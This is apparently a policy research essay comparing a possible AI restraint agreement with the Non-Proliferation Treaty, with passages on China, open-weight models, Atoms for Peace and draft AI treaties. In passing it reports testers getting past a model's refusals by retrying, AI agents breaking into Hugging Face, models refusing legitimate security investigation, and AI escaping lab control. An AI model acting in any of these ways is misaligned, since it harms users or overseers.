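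The harder problem is that restricted countries would give up more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. A non-nuclear state forgoes only the bomb and can still run reactors, whereas a state that promised not to train frontier AI would forgo its own most capable models for medicine and business as well as for war. The closest nuclear parallel is the American attempt in 2004 to stop more countries from enriching uranium, which even governments with no interest in a bomb resisted. An unfair AI agreement would therefore probably do more harm than an unfair nuclear one.

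### Complaining before there is a treaty

Non-nuclear states made the complaint about Article VI mostly after they had signed the treaty, when they had little leverage left. Governments would complain about an AI bargain while its terms were still open, so the closer precedent is the negotiation of 1965 to 1968. Complaints about inequality during that negotiation helped to produce Article VI, the American and British offers to accept inspectors, and a first term of 25 years rather than a permanent treaty.

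Those concessions did not oblige the nuclear powers to give up any warheads. Still, non-nuclear states won more by complaining in these three years than in most of the decades that followed, except in 1995, when the treaty's backers again needed their agreement. Because of its timing, a complaint about double standards in AI would require the United States to concede more, although many of the concessions might again be promises that are easy to make.

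In the 1960s, the United States also had a tacit partnership with the Soviet Union to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Asterisk, and the two governments could present a joint draft to other countries. The United States and China have no such understanding about AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarises them, think the nuclear treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

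Other governments had their own reason to sign in 1968, because they feared a neighbour's bomb. Few seem to fear a neighbour's frontier model this way. Some researchers attribute the difference to AI having had no Hiroshima, but Röhrlich calls it too simple to think that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several leading figures believed they could not stop the spread, and the IAEA did not exist until more than a decade after the bombings. Fear of AI might also grow slowly. Until more governments feel it, Washington would have to win signatures mainly by offering other benefits, and governments that thought the terms unfair could ask for more.

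### China as a near-equal

China and France could have joined the treaty as nuclear-weapon states from the start and kept their arsenals, but neither joined until 1992. China's Communist government, which had taken no part in writing the treaty and did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, denounced it as a superpower attempt to keep a monopoly. France refused to sign but said it would act as if it were a member.

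When France and China joined the treaty in 1992, its text was the same as in 1968, so neither had been waiting for fairer terms. The Cold War had ended, and both now saw more advantage in joining. Their long absence shows that a capable state may stay out of even a treaty that favours it, particularly if its rivals wrote the rules. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from Carl Robichaud's essay, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among the others that declined to join. The treaty became effective anyway, although China's help to Pakistan did serious damage.

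China's absence would hurt an AI bargain more than it hurt the nuclear treaty. Chinese companies publish capable models that any government can download, so a state that disliked the American terms could refuse them and still have good AI. China would also have more reason to refuse than it had in 1968, because the treaty offered it the same rights as the United States, while Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI would keep it behind. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States and looks for measures Beijing might accept. It considers agreements about AI's role in nuclear weapons more promising than a return to superpower treaties.

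However, much of this would not result from a loss of legitimacy. China wants frontier AI for its own sake and would probably reject even a fair request to forgo it. Unfairness would matter more to countries that could not train such models themselves and were deciding whose rules to follow.

### Companies hold the technology

In 1968 President Johnson could make promises about American warheads because his government owned them. Companies make the most important AI decisions. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Each company head can decide to release a model that other people might later use to harm millions.

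An American promise to limit frontier AI would therefore depend on a law or on the companies' consent. Foreign governments might reasonably doubt it, especially as the existing White House accord with the companies is voluntary. These governments would also have a way to respond that non-nuclear states never had against the American arsenal. AI companies sell abroad, so a government that felt cheated could fine them or bar them from public contracts. The European Union has already fined Google billions of euros in competition cases.

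Private ownership could also make a promise easier to check. A legislature can order a company to admit auditors, while no outsider can compel the United States to open a weapons laboratory. But Congress has not passed such a law, and for now the companies' role makes an American promise less credible.

### Leads that last months

India is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, more than fifty years after its first test. Technical leads in AI are much shorter. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months in early December.

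The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead there as substantial, though it concedes that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model quality. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this a lead of several years.

People once expected the nuclear powers' lead to shrink quickly too. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. By 1973 only two more countries, China and Israel, had it. Governments can slow the spread of a technology, but with nuclear weapons they had a scarce material to guard.

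A short lead in AI makes inequality less permanent, which should reduce resentment, but it also makes a bargain harder to keep. States that promised in 1968 not to build a nuclear bomb knew what they were giving up, and the definition has barely changed since. Because the AI frontier keeps moving, a promise to stay behind it would mean giving up something different every few months. Negotiators would have to keep redefining the limit, and a dissatisfied government could ask for better terms each time. It could also wait a few months and download something close to what it had given up. On balance, agreement seems likely to require more concessions, even if governments are less angry about the inequality.

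### Does arms control succeed only between equals?

Some American analysts think a deal with China is impossible for now because the two countries are not equal in AI. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under President Biden, makes this case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He writes that the two sides in every bilateral agreement on strategic arms were either at overall parity or one had already decided it could not win. He argues that no trailing state in these cases accepted limits on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up.

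In *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), Mahmood, a columnist for a Pakistani newspaper, reduced the argument to the claim that past treaties succeeded because they regulated power between equals. McGuire's own example of the 1987 missile treaty shows that this version is wrong. His fuller claim needs a longer test, which can include agreements and proposals he left out.

| Agreement or proposal | Balance at the time | Terms | Outcome |
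|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States ahead of Japan | Battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 | Japan signed, then gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly of the bomb | International control of dangerous nuclear work | The Soviet Union refused |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States had several times as many warheads | Only underground tests allowed | Both signed |
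| SALT I, 1972 | Rough overall parity | The Soviet Union kept more missiles, but no limit on warheads per missile, where the United States led | Both signed |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union ahead in these missiles but struggling to afford the arms race | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 | Both signed |
| Statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | The United States had several times as many warheads as China | A human, not AI, decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Both agreed, without a treaty |

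The test ban of 1963 fits McGuire's claim badly. The Soviet Union was far behind but did not think it had lost, and it later caught up. McGuire answers that the limits were identical and that both sides had already tested a great deal. It also helped that the treaty allowed underground testing, so the Soviet Union could keep developing weapons. In an earlier article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire instead attributed the agreements of 1963 to the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments.

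The naval treaty involved five countries, so it falls outside McGuire's category, but it doesn't fit the general idea well either. Japan accepted a smaller fleet, and the United States gave up a building programme that would have put it ahead of Britain. The limits held for over a decade, but many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and their demand for equality helped end the treaty. Their objection damaged the treaty's legitimacy more than the Article VI complaint has damaged that of the Nonproliferation Treaty, and it came from a country that was nearly an equal.

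McGuire's claim is also hard to refute. If a weaker state signs, he can say that it had given up hope of winning, and if the numbers are unequal, as in 1972, he can say that the overall balance was equal. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points to other conditions behind the American-Soviet agreements, including improving relations and a shared wish to spend less on arms. Since these coincided with parity in the 1970s, nobody can tell how much parity mattered by itself. The cases support a narrower conclusion, that a state which expects to catch up, as China does now, will rarely accept a limit that would stop it.

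### Should Washington widen its lead first?

McGuire concludes that the United States should make China lose hope of catching up. In his article before the Beijing summit, he put the American lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He wants Washington to stop China from buying American chips, renting them abroad, smuggling them or making its own with American technology. He estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. If China were far behind, he argues, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its promises for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

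The Baruch Plan gives reason to doubt this. The United States was a few years ahead of the Soviet Union and had the world's only nuclear weapons, yet Soviet leaders refused the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. McGuire could reply that they still believed they could catch up, but if a monopoly did not discourage them, it is unclear why an 18-month lead would discourage China. The size of the lead was only part of the problem, since Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame Cold War tensions, secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure.

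The plan would also take time. If China advances at a fraction *f* of the American pace, the American lead grows by 1 − *f* months every month. Widening the lead from 8 months to 18 would take 10 months if Chinese progress stopped completely, and 20 months if China advanced at half the American pace. At that rate, reaching a 24-month lead would take 32 months. Amodei feared in September that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, Washington would still be building up its bargaining position when it most needed an agreement. In the meantime, it could not slow its own companies much without slowing the growth of its lead.

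China might not wait either. An essay in Lawfare argues that a country falling behind in a race for decisive military technology has a strong incentive to attack the leader before it is too late. The pressure would also add to China's existing complaint about export controls. McGuire wants to exclude these controls from talks, although by his own account Chinese diplomats used the only previous AI dialogue, in 2024, to object to them.

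Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favour pressure, but their aim is a mutual deal. They think Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to encourage one, because China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. China would resent the threat, but could accept the resulting deal without accepting inferiority.

Parrack gives a reason not to wait at all. If the main American advantage is computing power, the United States could cap how much of it companies use for research, keep using AI widely, and remain ahead. Washington could then offer some restraint of its own at the start of negotiations. But Chinese developers have so far done well with much less computing power, so the advantage may protect the United States less than Parrack expects.

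The United States and China can make smaller agreements without waiting for parity or for one side to widen its lead. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think the two countries are not ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the 2024 principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. Neither country would have to give up a capability it wants, so this is easier to agree on than a promise to forgo frontier AI.

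## Would promoting open models soften the complaint or sharpen it?

Promoting open-weight models would probably soften the complaint in countries that mainly want to use AI, but it would sharpen the complaint in countries that the United States asked to give up their own frontier models because such models are dangerous. Apart from fairness, open models also make a bargain less attractive to any government that can download a nearly equivalent model for free.

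### Why release could soften the complaint

The five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons and offered other countries only civil technology. But when a company publishes a model's weights, a health ministry in Kenya can run the same model as a bank in New York, provided it has the chips.

Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, but they can adapt an open one to their own languages and laws, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives some modest examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone.

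Open models can also be much cheaper. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of long hacking tests. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A government that downloads a model also knows that nobody can take it away. On 12 June, Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone,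 including Americans, whereas a model someone had already downloaded would have kept working.

The developer of a closed model can also refuse particular kinds of work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable. It said the models "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2. A foreign security agency might reasonably prefer a model it can use under its own rules.

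An open model released by an American company is in one respect a better concession than anything the nuclear powers offered, because no one, including a later president, can take it back. The disarmament steps of 2000 depended on later governments, and several had failed within five years. Matthew Fuhrmann made a similar point about civil nuclear aid in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but Iraqi scientists kept the knowledge they had gained from France and other suppliers.

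However, this protects only the models that companies have already published. A downloaded model will work as well in two years as it does today, but by then other countries will be using much better ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* criticizes American open releases as "voluntary and one-off occurrences" that developers cannot plan around. A country that built its public services on American open models would still depend on American companies to keep publishing new ones. It would also have no more say than before in who may train a frontier model.

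### Why release could sharpen the complaint

If Washington asked a country to forgo frontier AI, it would have to explain why, and the obvious reason is that such models are dangerous. But a developer that openly releases a dangerous model gives up most of its means of limiting the danger. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI writes that these options are "lost permanently" after an open release. Users can also often undo an open model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they got past its occasional refusals by trying again a few times.

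Suppose the United States encouraged its companies to publish such models and asked Brazil not to train one. A Brazilian official could ask why a model that any criminal may download is too dangerous for an elected government to build. Jaswant Singh asked a similar question about nuclear deterrence, but the nuclear powers had a better answer than the United States would have. They kept their weapons but promised under Article I not to give them to anyone else, which fitted their claim that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous.

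The official might suspect that Washington's real motive was commercial, and could quote American supporters of open models as evidence. Just Security argues that the country whose models become the basis of AI worldwide will "collect the commercial returns" and gain lasting influence over security and standards. The White House promotes open models partly for their "geostrategic value". These are normal reasons for a government to support an industry, but if the same government also asked other countries not to compete at the frontier, it would seem to want them as customers.

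In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank disputes that open models are so dangerous. He argues that the main obstacle for a would-be biological attacker is a lack of laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and that closed models can supply much of the same text anyway. He would rather strengthen biosecurity directly. If he is right, the United States can justify publishing its models, but it also loses its main reason for asking other countries not to build such models.

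Dario Amodei's view raises the opposite problem. In the July statement published by Anthropic, he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy. If so, Washington has good reason to ask for restraint and equally good reason not to let American companies publish such a model.

The two policies fit together better if the main danger comes from developing new frontier models. For example, AI systems that help build their successors might escape control inside a laboratory, and the risk would rise with the number of countries racing to build such systems. A government that believed this could publish older models and still ask others not to train new ones. But American companies would keep training new models, so other countries could still complain of unequal rights.

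### What happened after Atoms for Peace

The United States has previously shared a technology that has both civil and military uses. At first it kept nearly all nuclear information secret under a 1946 law, and it tried to buy up the world's uranium and thorium. But on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that his country would help others use nuclear technology peacefully. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, American officials changed course largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help too, and they feared a Soviet propaganda victory in the developing world.

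Officials also hoped that nuclear exports would disprove the Communist charge that the United States was "concerned solely with the destructive uses of the atom". The American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office.

The programme was generous. The United States trained foreign scientists at a new school, declassified hundreds of studies, helped other countries build small research reactors and signed cooperation agreements with more than two dozen governments. From 1954, American companies could export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. At a 1955 trade fair in New Delhi, nearly two million people visited an American exhibit with a 30-foot-high reactor diagram.

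In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the reactor's design ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. India also bought chemical processing equipment from the United States and Europe, and American training helped it learn to separate plutonium from used fuel. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device developed with the help of CIRUS and the American heavy water.

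American officials had understood the risk in general. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had plutonium. But officials enforced their own rules loosely and never suspected that the head of India's programme wanted a bomb.

Sharing also helped nonproliferation. Atoms for Peace led to the creation of the IAEA and the first safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association article, such controls later helped detect and stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. The offer of civil technology later became Article IV of the 1968 treaty.

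There is less evidence that sharing made recipients more willing to accept unequal rules. India took American aid for years and then rejected the treaty. Fuhrmann's dissertation counts the agreements that entitled each country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge between 1950 and 2000. The average was about 15, while Argentina had 92, Brazil 70 and India 39. These three were among the treaty's most persistent critics, probably because countries with serious nuclear programmes had more to lose from its restrictions. But Japan and Italy each had more than a hundred agreements, and both joined the treaty. Aid evidently did not prevent the complaint, though the critics might have been more hostile without it.

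In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements to test whether civil aid helped nuclear weapons to spread. He found that countries receiving aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, particularly if they faced security threats. Even help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk. He argues that aid makes a weapon easier to build and tempts governments to consider building one.

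In the earlier analysis in his dissertation, each additional agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by about 11 per cent. Having a long-standing rival raised it by 868 per cent, to nearly ten times as high. Because the effects multiply, about 22 extra agreements would match the effect of one rival. Aid therefore mattered much less than rivalry, but suppliers could decide whether to give aid and could do little about most rivalries. Some of the link between aid and weapons programmes may also exist because governments already interested in weapons sought more civil help.

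The findings in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) are more reassuring. Countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed once they had started a weapons programme. A power programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but foreign intelligence agencies can watch its reactors and purchases, and inspectors usually visit its plants. A country that relies on nuclear power also has more to lose from sanctions.

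Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so both could be right. Fuhrmann counted agreements to share technology, including those for training and research, while Miller looked at countries operating or building nuclear power reactors. Knowledge may raise the risk of proliferation while continued dependence on suppliers lowers it.

A country that downloads a model gets the technology without this dependence. It need not come back for fuel, admit inspectors or tell anyone what it is doing. Washington cannot take the model back if the country breaks a promise, which makes the release a credible gift but useless for enforcement. The country still needs chips, which are harder to hide and which suppliers can withhold. Closed models are more like Miller's power stations, because the developer can see how customers use them and can cut off their access.

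The United States could limit nuclear aid to countries that promised not to use it for weapons, however badly it enforced those promises. It cannot offer open models as a reward for joining an agreement to restrain AI, because countries that don't join can download them too. Promoting open models might still earn it goodwill.

### How far open models lag behind

Supporters of both policies could reply that companies rarely publish their most advanced models. If open models are always somewhat behind, the United States could publish the older ones and ask other countries to forgo only the newest. Whether that is consistent depends partly on how far behind the open models are.

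Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

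The gap is always changing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

Estimates also depend on what researchers test. The research group Epoch AI uses a single index of overall ability, while *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions to tests with secret ones.

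| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
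| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Open models may look better on public tests because developers can tune their models to those tests. Open models' lag in hacking matters more for safety than their general lag, and it has been shrinking. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

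### Would a threshold make the two policies consistent?

A lag does not by itself make an open model safe, because a model that is six months behind can do whatever the best closed models could do six months ago. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models followed six months later, anyone could have the same ability by October. AISI values the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare. Companies can repair a lot of software in six months, but if Amodei is right about biology, that would be far too little time to prepare for an engineered virus.

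If Washington told other countries that a certain level of AI ability was too dangerous for them to develop, it could not consistently let American companies publish models at that level six months later, unless defences had improved by then.

A fixed capability threshold would work better. Washington could let American companies publish any model below the threshold and ask other countries not to train models above it. Washington would then never ask a country to forgo something that everyone could download, so it could answer the Brazilian official's question.

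This would eventually end the promotion of better open models. As the frontier advanced, American companies would have to keep more and more of their models closed, until better defences justified raising the threshold. The White House wants leading open models to be American, but it would have to accept that Chinese companies might publish better ones.

Testers would also struggle to judge whether a model falls below the threshold. AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not try everything that might improve their performance. Once a developer has published a model, thousands of people will try to improve it. A model that passed narrowly could therefore cross the threshold after its release, when nobody could recall it. Negotiators would have to set the threshold low enough to leave some margin.

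The Manhattan Institute has proposed a similar domestic scheme. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations, and they would withhold any that failed. Foreign users could then depend more on American releases. But the plan is meant for competing with China, and a government asked to forgo frontier AI would probably want the same test to apply to everyone.

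Even a well-designed threshold would settle only the argument about danger. The complaint about unequal rights would remain, because some countries would still have to stop at the threshold while American companies went past it.

### An illustrative bargain

An example with made-up numbers can show when resentment would matter. Suppose access to frontier AI is worth 100 to a country, each month of lag reduces that value by 5, and the country would lose 20 by giving up its own frontier models. It gets access to American closed models if it signs the bargain, and otherwise uses the best open model it can find.

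With an open model three months behind, the outside option is worth 85, so signing gains the country 15 in access. That is less than the 20 it gives up, so the country refuses. With an open model six months behind, the outside option is worth 70, so signing gains the country 30 and leaves it 10 ahead.

Now suppose the country also resents the terms. If *L* is the lag in months and *R* is what the country would give up to avoid accepting terms it thinks unfair, the net benefit of signing is 5*L* − 20 − *R*.

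| Lag of best open model | Gain in access | After giving up own models | With resentment worth 5 | With resentment worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | −5 | −10 | −17 |
| 6 months | 30 | +10 | +5 | −2 |

At six months, the country refuses the bargain if its resentment is worth 12 and accepts if it is worth 5. Promoting open models would therefore save the agreement if it lowered resentment from 12 to 5, and wreck it if it raised resentment from 5 to 12. At three months, the country refuses even if it considers the terms perfectly fair, and someone who heard its speeches about double standards might wrongly blame the double standards for the refusal.

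The June cut-off suggests another reason to refuse. If the country expected to lose frontier access a third of the time and fall back on open models, its gain at six months would drop from 30 to 20, which would only just make up for what it gave up, even without counting any resentment.

A country that could never have trained a frontier model gives up little by promising not to. If it loses nothing by signing, instead of 20, then signing is worth 15 even at a three-month lag, which is enough to outweigh resentment of 12. The easiest countries to persuade are therefore those the agreement would restrain least.

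### If only the United States stopped

The country in the example can choose the best open model from anywhere, which is now a Chinese one. If American companies stopped publishing weights, it would still have a model three months behind and would still refuse to sign. Frank argues more generally that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. Just Security adds that American restraint would send more users to Chinese models, which already account for 41 per cent of the past year's Hugging Face downloads.

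Even if Chinese companies stopped publishing open models, the effect would be gradual, because people would keep the models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be four months behind the frontier after one month and six months behind after three. The table shows the position after a year, assuming that the frontier kept advancing at the same rate, anyone still publishing kept to their present lag, and nobody else filled the gap.

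| Who stops publishing | Lag of best open model after a year | Value of outside option | Benefit of signing, before resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 85 | −5 |
| United States only | 3 months | 85 | −5 |
| China only | 6 months | 70 | +10 |
| Both | 15 months | 25 | +55 |

American restraint makes no difference unless China also stops, in which case it makes a large one. Similarly, promoting American open models does not improve the outside option while they are worse than Chinese ones. But if an American company published a model only two months behind the frontier, the country would lose 10 instead of 5 by signing.

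Washington faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it could not prevent others from sharing nuclear technology. France and India negotiated an agreement on reactors in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* traces the agreement partly to their shared opposition to American secrecy. Eisenhower's officials expected the Soviet Union to become another supplier and decided to compete. Competing was a reasonable response to losing control of the supply, but it also helped India get the reactor and materials for its 1974 test.

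Some governments would not treat Chinese and American models as interchangeable. The Manhattan Institute notes that Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules, and that independent testers found their models easier to hijack. For a government that refused to use Chinese models, the value of staying outside the agreement would depend on the American lag of about six months, and ending American releases would make signing more attractive. But Washington would then worsen the alternatives of governments that had chosen to rely on American technology, and they might resent that more than the agreement's original terms.

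## What terms would make an AI restraint bargain harder to attack as unequal?

An AI restraint bargain would be hardest to attack as unequal if American companies had to stop at the same threshold as everyone else and foreign inspectors could confirm that they had. Those two terms would also require the biggest concessions from the United States. Obligations with deadlines and firm guarantees of access would require smaller concessions and would still address complaints that non-nuclear states have made for decades.

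Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system whose development takes more than an agreed amount of computation. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed that the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency like the IAEA, which would agree limits on computation with its members. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

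In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman address their proposal to AI companies rather than governments. They want the companies to agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

| Term | Scher and colleagues | OpenAI |
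|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | Same training limits for every member, but the United States and China run the agreement | Same limits for every frontier developer |
| Threshold that binds the leader | Yes, in units of computation | Yes, but with no figure for the first limit |
| Dated duties | Yes, within 120 days | The first limit depends on whether people can still monitor models |
| Inspection of the leader | American and Chinese inspectors on site | Does not say who would check |
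| Fixed term | No, but a review every three years | Limits can loosen as safety methods improve |
| Guaranteed access | To chips, under supervision, but not to other members' models | Neither of its two principles covers access |

### One rule for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has no privileged class of members. Every member must declare any chemical weapons it has, destroy them under international inspection, and admit inspectors to its chemical industry. The convention has 193 members, two more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

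India's behaviour suggests that equality helped. India still refuses to join the nuclear treaty, but it joined the chemical convention at the start, admitted having a stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009. However, India valued nuclear weapons far more than chemical ones, so fairness may explain only part of the difference.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well against declared stockpiles. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of them, more than 72,000 tonnes. The two largest owners, Russia and the United States, missed both the original 2007 deadline and the 2012 limit on extensions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Iran complained about the American delay, but no member left. Other governments could at least see inspectors counting the weapons as they were destroyed.

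The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked less well against governments that cheat. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none has ever done so. The United States made an exception for itself in 1998, when Congress allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

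Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from this convention. Their draft would ban every member, including the United States and China, from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some well-known open-weight models of 2025 needed. This ban would treat members much more equally than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

But the draft gives the two leading countries, the United States and China, control of the agreement. They would be the first members of its executive council, each with a veto. The council could amend the agreement without other members' consent. Any country that wanted to train a medium-sized model, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A challenge inspection would also need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own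 laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention is fairer on challenge inspections, because its council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement would work without these two countries and that a small council can act quickly. Both points are reasonable, but neither requires letting a country veto an inspection of itself. Washington could give up that veto and add a few council seats that other members fill by election. Decisions would then be slower, and Washington might face an inspection it thought malicious.

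The draft also contains something like the nuclear treaty's cut-off date of 1967. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the training limit. Their owners, mostly American and Chinese companies, could keep using them but not retrain them extensively, while a country without such a model could never train one of its own. This is less unfair because anyone can run the models whose weights are published. To remove the rest of the inequality, the owners of the closed models would have to share access to them or switch them off.

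### A threshold that also binds the leader

A limit only on publishing model weights would leave countries with unequal rights to train models. A more equal bargain would set two thresholds for all developers in every country. They could not publish the weights of a model above the lower threshold, and they could not train a model above the higher threshold, even if they kept its weights private. Between the two thresholds, a Brazilian company would have the same right as an American company to train a model and the same duty to keep its weights private.

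Washington would have to end its promotion of the most capable open-weight models and make its own companies stop at the higher threshold. Chinese developers would face the same release limit and would at first have more to give up, since they publish the best open models.

Deciding what to measure is difficult. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. Inspectors can estimate computation from the number of chips and how long they run. But better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If this continued for three years, a model at the limit would be as capable as one that takes about 27 times as much computation today. Their draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, and has governments interview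 researchers and monitor where they work. These measures would place a heavy burden on scientists in every member country.

OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that predicting the text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next important change in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

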